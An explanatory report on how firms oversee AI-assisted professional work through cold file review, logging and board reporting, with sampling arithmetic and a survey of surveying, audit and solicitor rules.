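# Cold review of AI-assisted work and reporting to boards as oversight controls in firms

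## What cold review, logging and board reporting are

Cold review is a check of a finished file by someone who did not work on it. Accountancy and law firms used it on human work long before they had AI, and some now plan to rely on it for work that AI systems draft, calculate or send. Firms usually combine it with logging and board reporting. A log is an automatic record of what an AI system received, did and produced, and who approved it. A board report is management's regular account to the directors or managing partners, often a one-page dashboard of measures.

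Firms use these controls when they can no longer read everything. One example is Garfield.Law, an English law firm that serves its clients through an AI system instead of human lawyers. In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, its founder, Philip Young, described checking every output himself during the rollout and later moving to sampling based on risk. A log accumulates even if nobody reads it, so the practical question for such a firm is what reading it and reporting to the board add.

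### One matter, from instruction to board meeting

In an invented example, a wholesaler asks a law firm on 3 March to renew its contract with a retailer. The firm opens a *matter*, which is one piece of client work with its own file, such as a claim, a contract or a valuation. A solicitor hands the drafting to an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, without an instruction for each step. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, uses nearly the same definition. Because the agent drafts the contract, this is an *AI-assisted matter*, meaning one in which an AI tool or agent produced, changed or sent something that the work relied on.

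The agent takes a clause limiting the wholesaler's liability from the firm's precedent bank, its store of model clauses. The clause is out of date because the firm replaced it in January after a court ruling, but somebody left the old version in the bank. The agent adapts the clause to the deal, assembles the contract and asks for permission to send it. The solicitor approves. The agent emails the contract to the wholesaler on 9 March, both parties sign a week later, and the firm closes the file on 31 March.

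The log has an entry for every one of these steps: the instruction and the papers that came with it, the name and version of the clause, the draft, the solicitor's name beside the approval, the time of the email. In a sense the error is already on record, since anyone who looked up the version number and remembered January would see it. Nobody has a reason to look. The firm could run an *automated reader* over the log, meaning software, often another AI model, that scans all logs or outputs and flags some for a person. That would probably catch the old clause if someone had given the software a list of current clauses to compare against. (Someone who kept such a list might well have cleaned out the bank.)

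*Pre-release review* is review of work before it reaches a client, a court or the public. Here it would take place after the draft and before the email, on 9 March at the latest. Auditors call it hot review. For audits that require it, the FRC's *ISQM (UK) 1*, the standard by which British audit firms manage quality, requires the reviewer to finish on or before the date of the audit report. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditing, bars the partner in charge of such an audit from dating the report until the reviewer has given notice that the review is complete.

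It's hard to tell whether the wholesaler's contract was reviewed before release. The solicitor gave permission to send it, but the FRC distinguishes authorising an agent to proceed at a control point from reviewing a final output for accuracy and completeness. The approval entry in the log would look the same whether the solicitor read the contract through or never opened it. The Law Gazette reported that Garfield.Law's regulator asked for a further check and required the client's approval for every step. Clients can correct the facts that way, but few would recognise a superseded clause.

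Cold review happens after a file closes. In April the firm lists the quarter's 2,000 AI-assisted matters, draws 50 at random, and gives each to a solicitor from another team, who spends 90 minutes reviewing it. The firm and these figures are invented, and the figures are not a recommended rate of review.

The list of 2,000 is the *sampling frame*, the list from which the firm draws its sample. If a solicitor pasted a contract into a public chatbot and recorded nothing, that matter is not on the list and can't be selected for review, however large the sample. The 50 files are a *dip sample*, a small random selection of outputs or files taken at regular intervals for checking. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) makes dip samples compulsory for chartered surveyors who automate outputs or produce them in high volume. A firm can also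 take a dip sample of outputs an hour after the agent produces them, rather than waiting for the file to close, and so learn of a problem much sooner.

Suppose the wholesaler's file is among the 50, and the reviewer opens it on 21 April, about six weeks after the email. She may still miss the clause. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of real defects in a file that the reviewer notices, and an old clause is hard to notice because it reads well. If she does notice it, the firm has to repair the wholesaler's contract and find out how the clause got there. The FRC asks audit firms to do both. A firm that corrects a bad audit report must still work out whether its own system let the error through, and why.

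In this case the precedent bank caused the defect, so the firm runs a *look-back*, a search of earlier files for a defect that a review has found. The firm searches the log for the version number and gets a list of every contract that contains the old clause. Without a log, people would have to open the files one by one.

The board meets on 19 May, ten weeks after the email. The wholesaler's name is unlikely to come up, but the directors might see a line such as "50 files reviewed, four with findings, one traced to an outdated precedent, corrections under way", next to figures on revenue and complaints. In British audit firms, whoever runs the monitoring must at least tell the people ultimately responsible for quality (the chief executive, the managing partner or the managing board) what monitoring took place, how severe and widespread the deficiencies are, and what the firm is doing about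 them.

### Why one control can't stand in for another

A log preserves evidence. Walker argues in an opinion article, *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, that courts increasingly expect parties to show where their documents and analysis came from, so a firm will need to show how an agent arrived at an output and which sources it used. That is a good reason to keep a log, but it applies once somebody has questioned the work. The log of the wholesaler's matter would be just as complete if the clause had been the right one. Software can detect some process defects in a log, such as a missing approval or an email to an unknown address, but the wholesaler's matter had none.

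A review judges quality by comparing the file with what a competent professional would have done. This takes time and skill, and it produces only an opinion. Trevor Smith, then head of quality assurance at ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, said in ICAEW's *Hot and cold file reviews for high audit standards* (2021) that a cold review does not by itself put anything right, and that the department saw firms carry out very thorough reviews and then fail to act on them. Smith was talking about audits done by people, but the point seems to apply at least as much to AI-assisted work.

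A board report gives the review's findings to directors, who judge what to do about them and can change budgets, tools and policy. The reviewer in April can ask a colleague to correct the wholesaler's contract. She can't suspend the agent across the firm, pay for someone to maintain the precedent bank, or require a second solicitor to read every liability clause before it goes out. The directors can, but they haven't read the files, so they depend on the findings reported to them.

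A firm could skip the review and build the board's page from the log alone, listing matters handled, share approved and average time to approval. All of these figures could look good in the quarter when the old clause went out, which is the basic reason to add review to logging. This argument rests on how the controls are designed. Whether reviewers find enough in practice to justify their time is an empirical question.

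### Which defects a late review can still help with

Cold review is late by definition, and how much the delay matters depends on the defect. An *isolated error* is confined to one matter, such as a delivery date that the agent misread in one client's email. A *systematic fault* has one cause, such as an outdated precedent, and recurs across many matters. Walker warns that a single superseded clause in a precedent bank can spread errors across dozens of matters if an agent relies on it.

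If an error is isolated, a random sample helps only the client whose file is in it. But any one of the affected files can expose a systematic fault, and the look-back then covers the files that nobody sampled. Along the same lines, the FRC suggests to audit firms that similar findings on several audits may indicate a systemic issue.

AI may shift the mix towards systematic faults. Twenty solicitors using one agent, with the same prompts and precedent bank, are more likely to share a mistake than twenty working from memory, whose mistakes will vary. In an example from the FRC, an AI tool scores a company's contracts for risk, and the scores determine which ones the auditor tests. The audit firm does not have a person check the scoring contract by contract. It tests the tool beforehand and tells auditors to watch for signs, as they work through the selected contracts, that the tool is systematically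 sorting them wrongly.

The two kinds of defect are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Language models sometimes fabricate information, such as a court case that does not exist. Each fabrication is different and sits in one file, so it looks isolated, and searching other files for the same text would find nothing. But the model's tendency to fabricate can affect every matter it is used on. A reviewer who finds one invented case therefore learns that other files may contain fabrications, but not which ones.

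It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. Harm is reversible if the firm can still put it right at tolerable cost when the defect comes to light, and irreversible otherwise. For example, a client may permanently lose legal professional privilege (the right to keep legal advice secret) if confidential information about them is put into public AI tools. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, warned of this in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI*. If privilege is lost this way, a reviewer who discovers the mistake six weeks later can't restore it.

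The two distinctions cut across each other, as these invented cases show:

| | Harm still reversible | Harm irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated error | A wrong delivery date in one contract. Cold review helps if that file is in the sample. | The agent emails one client's papers to that client's opponent. Cold review comes too late. |
| Systematic fault | An old liability clause in many contracts. One finding and a look-back can lead to the repair of all of them. | Staff routinely paste client papers into a public chatbot. Cold review can stop the practice but can't restore what clients have lost. |

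Much harm moves from the left column to the right as time passes. On 8 March the solicitor could have fixed the wholesaler's clause in a minute. By 21 April the firm needs the retailer to agree to an amendment, which the retailer has little reason to do for free. After a lost shipment and a lawsuit, the clause is probably beyond repair. An agent that can send documents shortens the early period when mistakes are easy to fix. Walker says a model that drafts a bad clause is an inconvenience while a lawyer still reads the draft, but a potential disaster once an agent updates the contract and emails it unprompted. Where the harm is irreversible from the moment of release, only a check before release protects the client concerned.

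### Where cold review comes from

File review is a fairly recent practice in law. In Legal Action Group's *Watching brief*, a former auditor for the Legal Aid Board, which then ran publicly funded legal work in England and Wales, recalls that solicitors used to see looking through a colleague's files as an intrusion and an implied criticism. A suspicious partner might wait until the colleague was on holiday to look. In the early 1990s the Board added supervision and file review to its standards for legal aid firms and sent its staff to check that the reviews took place.

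A more formal version followed in 2005. Under the Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2025), outside practitioners read a random sample of 12 files from a firm and rate the firm's work in that area of law. They look for patterns across the sample rather than averaging the file scores, and good work in some files doesn't necessarily make up for bad work in others. The Agency counts more than 6,600 such reviews in England and Wales.

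In accountancy, cold review developed around the audit file. Under CPA Ireland's *Hot and Cold File Review Process*, an independent third party reads the file after the accountant has signed and issued the report, and the firm must then respond to the findings with a plan that includes deadlines. The FRC calls this the inspection of completed engagements ("engagement" is an auditor's word for a matter) and requires it of every firm under its standard. Nobody who worked on the audit or did the pre-release review may inspect it.

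These schemes developed around human professionals, and some of their selection rules reflect this. The FRC has firms pick at least one finished audit for each partner over a cycle, on the sensible assumption that a partner's file is evidence of how that partner works. The assumption fits less well when an agent works on every partner's files, because a firm could cover all its partners on schedule and still see only a handful of the agent's tasks. Firms may be slow to adjust. In late November 2026, Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* said that everyday supervision of AI in law firms still looked mostly like supervision before AI.

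## How many errors a sample can detect

The invented law firm reviews 50 of its 2,000 AI-assisted matters each quarter. That sample could be more than enough or nearly useless, depending mostly on how common the defects are. Meat inspectors, auditors and vets use a simple formula to work out what a sample can detect. It applies unchanged to AI-assisted files, because the chance of drawing a bad file doesn't depend on who or what made it bad. Assumptions about reviewers and about how errors cluster are less safe to carry over from those fields.

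### The chance of finding at least one

Call the share of defective matters p. A file drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n files drawn independently are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one defective file is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service plans its sampling this way, and its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) sets out the derivation. If 5% of the law firm's matters are defective, the probability that all 50 files are sound is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one defective file. That chance falls to about 39% if 1% of matters are defective, and to about 5% if 0.1% are.

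A firm can also choose the chance of detection it wants and solve for n. For a 95% chance, n is log(0.05) divided by log(1 − p), rounded up. That gives 59 files when 5% of matters are defective, 299 when 1% are and 2,995 when 0.1% are. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the defect rate, so a firm that makes its agent ten times more reliable has to read about ten times as many files to keep the same chance of catching an error.

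The formula treats the list of matters as infinite. In a finite list, each sound file a reviewer draws makes the next one slightly more likely to be defective. If D of N files are defective, the first file is sound with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these probabilities for every file in the sample gives the exact chance of missing every defect. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies the same calculation to consignments of salamanders.

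The correction is small for the law firm at the higher defect rates, where it needs 58 files instead of 59 (at 5%) or 277 instead of 299 (at 1%). The correction matters when the sample is a large part of the list. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example in which a sample of 225 is enough for 500 items with a 1% error rate. At a 0.1% defect rate, the law firm's 2,000 matters contain two defective files, and the firm would have to read 1,553 files for a 95% chance of opening at least one of them.

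The correction applies only if the firm is asking about this quarter's files. If the firm wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes in general, the 2,000 matters are themselves a sample of the agent's work, and the simpler formula applies.

### Reviewers who miss things

In practice the reviewer notices only a share s of defects, her reviewer sensitivity, rather than all of them as assumed so far. A file produces a finding only if it is defective and she notices the defect, which has probability p × s, so the chance of at least one finding is 1 − (1 − ps)^n. Vets make the same adjustment for tests that miss some infected animals, as Stevenson (2021) explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. The value s = 0.7 used below is only an illustration, and a later section covers values measured in experiments on reviewers.

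| Share of matters defective | Chance of a finding in 50 files, s = 1 | Same, s = 0.7 | Files needed for 95%, s = 1 | Same, s = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 92% | 83% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 39% | 30% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

Reading more files can't always make up for imperfect reviewers. If two of the 2,000 files are defective, reviewers who read every file at s = 0.7 would find at least one of them only 91% of the time.

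Sensitivity probably isn't constant. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes how people who label data miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Its field experiment concerned medical labelling, but if the effect holds for file review, s is lowest when p is low, which is also when the firm needs the largest sample.

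The formula also assumes that a reviewer's chance of catching an error in one file is independent of whether she caught it in the others. This is doubtful for a systematic fault, because a solicitor who has never heard of January's court ruling will pass the old liability clause in every file. Suppose 70% of the firm's solicitors would always recognise the clause and 30% never would, and one solicitor reads the whole sample. With the clause in 5% of matters, the chance of a finding is 0.7 × 92%, or about 65%, rather than the 83% the formula gives. Dividing the files among several reviewers avoids most of this loss with little extra work.

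### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers find no defects in a sample of 50 files. If 5.8% of matters were defective, even perfect reviewers would get this result one time in 20. So at the usual 95% confidence, the firm can rule out only defect rates above about 6%, which is 120 matters out of 2,000. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean files. If reviewers catch only 70% of defective files (s = 0.7), the firm can rule out only rates above about 8%.

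The true rate may of course be zero. The point is that 50 clean files can't distinguish zero from 4%. *Financial Audit Manual*, from GAO (2026), builds this into the audit of government accounts through what it calls basic precision, a minimum allowance for sampling risk that applies even when auditors find no misstatement. (The manual defines it for samples of money amounts, but the logic is the same.)

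A firm can combine clean samples from several quarters. Four clean quarters make 200 files, which gives a much more useful upper limit on the error rate: 3/200, or 1.5%. But the files have to come from the same process, and a firm is likely to change its model, prompts or precedent bank over a year. After a big enough change, the count should probably restart from zero.

### Measuring errors and removing them

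A firm can measure its defect rate from a sample while removing almost no defects. A sample of 50 files from 2,000 covers 2.5% of them, so if errors are isolated, about 97.5% of the errors are in files that no reviewer opens. If 100 matters contain one isolated error each, the sample will on average include 2.5 of those errors, and at s = 0.7 the reviewers will on average notice fewer than two. The review will not help the other 98 or so clients.

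If 100 matters share the outdated liability clause, the chance of at least one finding is 83%, and one finding is enough for a look-back to identify all 100. On average, the same 75 hours of reading lead to about 83 repaired contracts when the errors have a common cause and fewer than two when they don't. This difference is most of the arithmetical case for cold review of AI-assisted work, but it depends on someone asking where the clause came from and on the log containing something to search for. GAO tells evaluators who find an error in such a sample that they can extend the review, perhaps to every item.

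As a measurement, 50 files are crude. *Governance by Evidence*, a study from 2025, is an example of a much larger check: people reviewed 1,000 of 19,405 publication records that an automated pipeline had classified. To justify the sample size, *Governance by Evidence* (2025) gives the standard 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The last factor is the adjustment for a finite list. With p at 5%, n at 50 and N at 2,000, the margin is about six percentage points, for a range from −1% to 11%. A defect rate can't be negative, so this approximation is unsuitable for a handful of rare errors. Exact methods avoid the problem, but the range stays wide. To get the margin down to one point, the firm would have to read about 955 files. So a quarterly review of 50 files can reveal that something is badly wrong, but directors can't tell from its figures whether the defect rate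 has risen from 3% to 5%.

### How long a fault runs before the sample meets it

The firm draws its sample after the quarter ends, so a fault that begins on the first day of a quarter runs for three months before a reviewer can open any affected file. If the fault affects 1% of matters, each quarterly sample has a 39% chance of including an affected one. On average, it takes about two and a half samples, or seven to eight months, for one to appear. At s = 0.7, the average time to a finding is about ten months, and there is a one-in-four chance that reviewers will find nothing in a whole year's samples.

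For larger faults, when a firm samples matters more than how many outputs it reads. Suppose an update to the agent on a Monday causes faults in 20% of its contracts, or about 30 a week. A quarterly sample of 50 is practically certain to include some of them, but by then 400 faulty contracts may have gone out. For about the same total effort, the firm could read four outputs a week as the agent produces them. It would then have a 59% chance of opening a faulty contract within one week and an 83% chance within two. These figures assume that reviewers notice the fault in every faulty contract they read, but the comparison wouldn't change much if they missed some. For AI-assisted work, where one update can change every team's output overnight, reading a few files often seems clearly better than reading many at once.

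### Choosing where to look

In a simple random sample, most of the files come from matters where little is likely to be wrong. The firm can instead use *stratified sampling*, dividing its list into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. It can then take more files from the risky groups.

Suppose that the agent itself sent documents to clients in 200 of the 2,000 matters, and that 10% of those 200 files are defective, compared with 0.5% of the other 1,800. A simple random sample of 50 files would include about five of the 200 and have roughly a 52% chance of including at least one defective file. If the firm instead draws 30 files from the 200 and 20 from the 1,800, that chance rises above 95% for the same number of files read.

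Each risky file in the sample represents about seven matters and each ordinary one represents 90, so the firm has to weight the results when it estimates the defect rate. If reviewers find three defects among the 30 risky files and none among the 20 ordinary ones, the weighted estimate is 1%, compared with 6% from the raw count.

GAO recommends this design to its own evaluators, with strata based on money value and likelihood of error. In its manual, GAO distinguishes a representative sample, which estimates the true error rate, from a corrective sample, which locates as many errors as possible to be fixed, and warns that no single sample can be the best for every purpose. A firm that wants to repair files should sample more heavily from the risky ones, while one that wants to know its error rate needs reasonable coverage of all files.

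A firm that reads only the risky files can miss new kinds of error, because it judges risk by the errors it already knows about. If a new fault appears in 10% of the ordinary matters and none of the risky ones, the 20 files drawn from the ordinary group have an 88% chance of including it. A sample confined to the risky group would never include it, however many quarters the sampling continued.

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested a milder version of this in a simulation of audits of AI agents' choices. In one scenario, the truth shifted while everything visible in the records stayed the same. With about 100 audits, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 93.9% of the time when the audits were chosen uniformly at random, and 88.9% when they were chosen using past errors, which also gave a larger average error. A cautious method adapted from earlier work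 was nearly as reliable as random selection and had a slightly smaller average error. The scenario was synthetic and deliberately harsh, so the size of the gap means little for a real firm, but its direction is what one would expect. GAO also mentions that random selection keeps the people under review from knowing which items will be picked.

Stratified sampling can make clustered errors easier to detect. Suppose a firm uses a little-known valuation tool in 40 of its 2,000 matters, and every output of the tool is wrong. The overall defect rate is 2%, and a simple random sample of 50 matters would miss all 40 about 36% of the time. If the firm had made the tool its own stratum, reviewing a single file from it would have been enough, provided the reviewer noticed the error. Systematic faults in AI-assisted work often affect one tool, model version or template, so these are natural strata,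 and the log should already contain the information needed to form them.

Clustering weakens a sample more when the firm selects whole teams to save trouble, because files from one team resemble each other and the tenth adds less information than the first. Stevenson gives the usual correction for animals in herds, a *design effect* of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each cluster and ρ measures how alike a cluster's members are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different clusters) to 1 (identical). If the law firm reads ten files from each of five teams and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the 50 files carry about as much information as 18 drawn from the whole list. At a 5% defect rate, the chance of finding at least one defective file falls from 92% to roughly 60%. The 0.2 is a guess; Stevenson reports that ρ is typically between 0 and 0.05 for non-communicable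 diseases. Teams that share an agent and a precedent bank might be so similar that it hardly matters which team the firm picks.

### Correcting an automated reader's count

An automated reader can go through all 2,000 files, so nothing is left to the luck of the draw. But it makes mistakes of its own, and for rare defects these can swamp the count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse an AI judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. If it flags a share q₁ of defective files and correctly clears a share q₀ of sound ones, the share of all files that it flags is

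q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

A reader that catches 80% of defective files and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones will flag 5.75% of all files when 1% are defective, nearly six times the true rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that an AI judge's high agreement with people does not protect against this kind of error, and warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on the judge's raw scores.

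The remedy is *prediction-powered inference*. People check a random subset of the files that the reader has read. The firm subtracts the people's rate from the reader's rate on that subset, then subtracts this difference from the reader's rate on all the other files.

For example, suppose the firm has people check 200 files at random, four times its usual sample, and they find 16 defective, or 8%. The reader missed one of those 16 and raised six false alarms, so it flagged 21 of the 200, or 10.5%, which is 2.5 points above the rate people found. It flagged 171 of the other 1,800 files, or 9.5%. Subtracting the 2.5 points gives a corrected estimate of 7%.

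Under Chen and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% margin is about 2.9 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would have given 8% with a margin of 3.8 points, and the firm would have needed about 335 human reviews to reach 2.9 that way. Using the reader therefore saved about 135 human reviews, a useful but modest gain.

The saving depends on how often the AI reader and the human reviewers disagree because, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the uncertainty from the human-checked files depends on the gaps between their answers. Had the reader raised 16 false alarms instead of six, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, wider than if the firm had ignored the reader. Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version of the method that gives a poor reader less weight. When the AI's verdicts carry no information, the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered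 Inference* (2026) reduce to the ordinary ones, so the firm needs as many human reviews as it would without AI.

Auditors have long used a similar method. In GAO's example of difference estimation, an agency's books show 5.1 million dollars of small purchases, and evaluators check 50 of the 10,000 items. The margin of error on the corrected total is about 726,000 dollars if they use only the checked values, and about 137,000 if they use the differences between checked and book values. This gain in precision is far larger than the law firm's because the book values followed the true ones closely and all 50 checked items had a difference that evaluators could use.

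When defects are rare, a sample contains few of them to learn from. GAO calls for at least ten nonzero differences and reports that some statisticians want 30. The law firm's 200 files produced seven disagreements, so even its margin of 2.9 points is shaky. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but if 5% of files are defective, 15 files will usually contain one defect or none. Letting a model choose which files people check doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that on one dataset of rare events, its ranges missed the true value far too often when human checks were limited.

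The estimate also depends on how accurate the human reviewers are. If they notice only 70% of defects, the method corrects the reader's count towards that 70%, and the estimate comes out too low. The 200 files must also be selected at random, because if people check only what the reader flagged, the firm will learn about the reader's false alarms but not about the defects it missed.

### One published rule: 10%, with a cap

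Few firms will do these calculations, and many will probably take a sample size from a rule or from software. Pullinger and Rowlands set neither an interval nor a number for the dip samples that surveyors must take. Chronity's *Quarterly dip-sampling*, the documentation of a compliance product for surveyors, specifies both. On the first day of each quarter, the software randomly selects 10% of the previous period's routine work, with a minimum of ten items and a maximum of 50. Routine work here means work that involved professional judgement but isn't a formal deliverable.

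The table applies the rule to different volumes, assuming that 1% of items are defective and that reviewers notice everything.

| Routine items in the quarter | Items reviewed | Share reviewed | Chance that the sample includes a defective item | Defective items outside the sample, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 41% | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% | 40% | 19.5 |
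| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 40% | 99.5 |

For up to 500 items, the rule sets the sample size as a percentage, which protects small firms poorly. *Statistical Quality Control*, a textbook on factory inspection, criticises the once-common practice of testing a fixed share of each batch. If 4% of pieces are defective, a 10% sample has an 81% chance of containing no defective pieces in a batch of 50, but less than a 2% chance in a batch of 1,000. The chance of finding a defect depends much more on the number of pieces tested than on the share.

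Above 500 items, the cap fixes the sample size, and the chance of detecting a systematic fault that affects 1% of the work stays almost flat at about 40%. A busy firm is therefore about as likely as a medium-sized one to find such a fault, although it will have reached many more clients by then. This makes the cap more reasonable than the falling share reviewed might suggest. For isolated errors, the capped review becomes steadily less relevant as volume grows. At 10,000 items, about 99.5% of these errors are outside the sample. Without the cap, the firm would review 1,000 items, almost certainly including some of the 100 affected by the systematic fault, but would still leave 90% of the isolated errors undetected.

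The cap on sample size is a bigger problem when faults are rarer, as they are in a large firm with a reliable agent. If 0.1% of 10,000 items are defective, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one defective item, while a sample of 50 has a 5% chance.

Chronity also tells reviewers not to redo the work, but to check whether the item really was routine and look for obvious unchecked errors. This keeps the review short, but s is probably well below 0.7 for a mistake that looks plausible. If s were 0.3 and 5% of items were defective, a sample of 50 would produce a finding only 53% of the time. Chronity describes a clean, recorded sample as the evidence an auditor wants to see. For a firm with 100 routine items a quarter, that evidence is ten items without a finding. The firm would still get that result more than one time in 20 if 24 of the 100 items were defective.

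## What professional rules require and how a file review is done

Chronity had to choose its own percentages because the surveyors' rule that its software helps firms follow contains no numbers. Pullinger and Rowlands wrote the rule for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), and it has applied to RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It is probably the clearest case of a profession requiring sample review of AI output. British auditors and solicitors have AI guidance that leaves more to each firm's judgement, alongside older rules about reviewing people's work.

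### Surveyors: a compulsory sample of no fixed size

The dip sample is an exception to a stricter rule. By default, RICS expects a written decision on the reliability of any AI output that materially affects the service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report. The decision must cover the assumptions behind the output, the main concerns about its reliability, whether anything could lessen them, and whether the firm can reasonably use the output for its purpose. A named and qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for the output's use.

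No firm could make a written decision about each of 10,000 automated valuations. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that scrutinising each output is generally neither necessary nor proportionate when a firm automates its outputs or produces them in high volume. But such outputs can still be unreliable, and the firm is still accountable for every one of them, so it must take randomised dip samples at regular intervals. This is reasonable, but a sample mainly gives the firm information about its process, so it only partly replaces written decisions, which protect the individual clients whose outputs they concern.

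The firm decides the size and timing of the sample, what volume counts as high, and who does the checking. The standard has no specific rule for a sample that turns up errors. If a surveyor concludes that an output can't reasonably be used, the firm must tell the client in writing and give its reasons, and this presumably covers outputs in a dip sample. But the standard doesn't expressly require the firm to check the rest of the batch or to stop using the tool in the meantime. A firm could find three bad valuations among 50, write to three clients and arguably comply. The wider problem ought to show up in the firm's risk register, which must include the risk of erroneous output and which the staff who decide on the firm's use of AI must review at least quarterly.

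RICS consulted on a draft in spring 2025 and received 71 responses. One suggestion was that a recognised third-party auditor should audit firms' AI. According to RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the expert working group thought a compulsory audit would be too onerous and costly, and would put firms off using AI. Firms could still commission an audit, and some already did. Only 61% of respondents thought the draft's expectations were realistic, and the paperwork for small firms was one of the main complaints. The cost argument is strongest for these firms and much weaker for a large firm that automates thousands of valuations, but the group wanted one standard for everybody, including sole traders.

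The group also rejected a more risk-based approach, with measures proportionate to each tool and its use, as too subjective to regulate effectively. The sampling rule seems inconsistent with that reasoning, because it sets no numbers and RICS will find it hard to show that any particular firm's sample was too small. One reason may be that surveyors had little experience of automated output. Of the consultation's respondents, 53% used only generic tools such as ChatGPT in their surveying services and 36% used no AI at all.

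### Auditors: human review for whatever risk remains

The FRC takes nearly the opposite view of risk. Its March 2026 guidance, written for the central teams that build AI tools in audit firms, treats human review as one of four safeguards against bad output. The others are the design of the system, the education and governance of staff, and *certification*, which means testing and approving a tool for a particular use. A firm decides how much review it needs by judging how much risk is left after the other three and how badly an unnoticed error would damage the audit. Reviewers can do less if a tool does well in testing and trained staff use it as intended, but they may have to do more if auditors write their own prompts, because central testing is then a weaker guide to how the tool will perform.

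One of the FRC's worked examples covers a tool that summarises a company's board minutes. The hypothetical audit firm requires the auditor to read the minutes as well. It uses the summary to direct the auditor's attention and pick up points a person might miss, so the tool's value doesn't depend on saving reading time. The firm considered whether a more complex system could make a lighter review acceptable, but decided it was too uncertain whether current models could be consistent enough. Because a person reads the minutes anyway, the firm can tolerate more errors when it certifies the tool.

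The weak point of this approach is the estimate of the remaining risk. A firm tests a tool on cases it chooses before general use, and then models, prompts and source documents change. The FRC suggests recertifying a tool when an update materially alters its performance, when the firm wants to use it for a different task, when problems appear, or after a certain time. It also suggests monitoring the tool for patterns of failure. It doesn't prescribe random sampling, although that would be the obvious way to check whether the error rate in live work matches the rate in testing.

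Separately, ISQM 1, the international standard behind the FRC's British version, already requires firms to inspect finished audits. These cold reviews can include AI-assisted audits, like any others. In the FRC's examples, the auditor notes on the audit file that the team used a tool and how the output affected the work, but the firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally. An inspector who opens only the audit file would therefore not learn how the firm had tested or prompted the tool.

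The American counterpart is QC 1000, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It requires audit firms to design quality control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year. The PCAOB adopted it in May 2024 and, in August 2025, postponed its effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026 (PCAOB, 2025). Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved amendments on 2 November 2026. Firms should therefore check the effective date against the amended text.

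American regulators share some of RICS's reluctance about requiring firms to use outsiders. Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, reports that the PCAOB proposed in June to drop a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Vien adds that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, plans to focus its inspections less on individual files and more on firms' systems. If inspectors open fewer files and no outside expert evaluates the system, more will depend on firms' own reviews.

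### Solicitors: the Mazur case and what a supervisor has to see

The current supervision rules for English solicitors come from a case about human staff. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only an authorised person, such as a solicitor, may conduct litigation, which covers formal steps such as issuing a claim. In 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but couldn't conduct it themselves, even under supervision. At many firms, experienced paralegals were running cases day to day, so the ruling caused considerable alarm. It stood until the Court of Appeal decided *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* on 31 March 2026.

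The appeal judges took "carry on" to mean directing, controlling and being responsible for the tasks, rather than performing them. A paralegal may therefore do any of the tasks as long as a solicitor keeps real responsibility for them. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) quotes Lady Justice Andrews's test, which is whether the unauthorised person is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised one, and warns that without proper supervision both commit an offence.

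The judges left the details of supervision to the regulators. They expected the right level to vary, according to Bevan Brittan's *Mazur Court of Appeal overturns restrictions on conduct of litigation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case. Some situations would call for tight control and approval in advance, while in others regular meetings and sampling of the work would be enough. So a solicitor can, at least sometimes, remain responsible for litigation without reading every document in it.

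*Misuse of AI*, the SRA's warning notice to solicitors, states that AI has no separate legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. A firm therefore can't simply treat an AI agent as the unauthorised person in *Mazur*, which was not a case about AI. The court's reasoning probably still applies, because it depends on what the solicitor does. If an agent issued claims that no solicitor had directed or looked at, it would be hard to argue that a solicitor was conducting the litigation.

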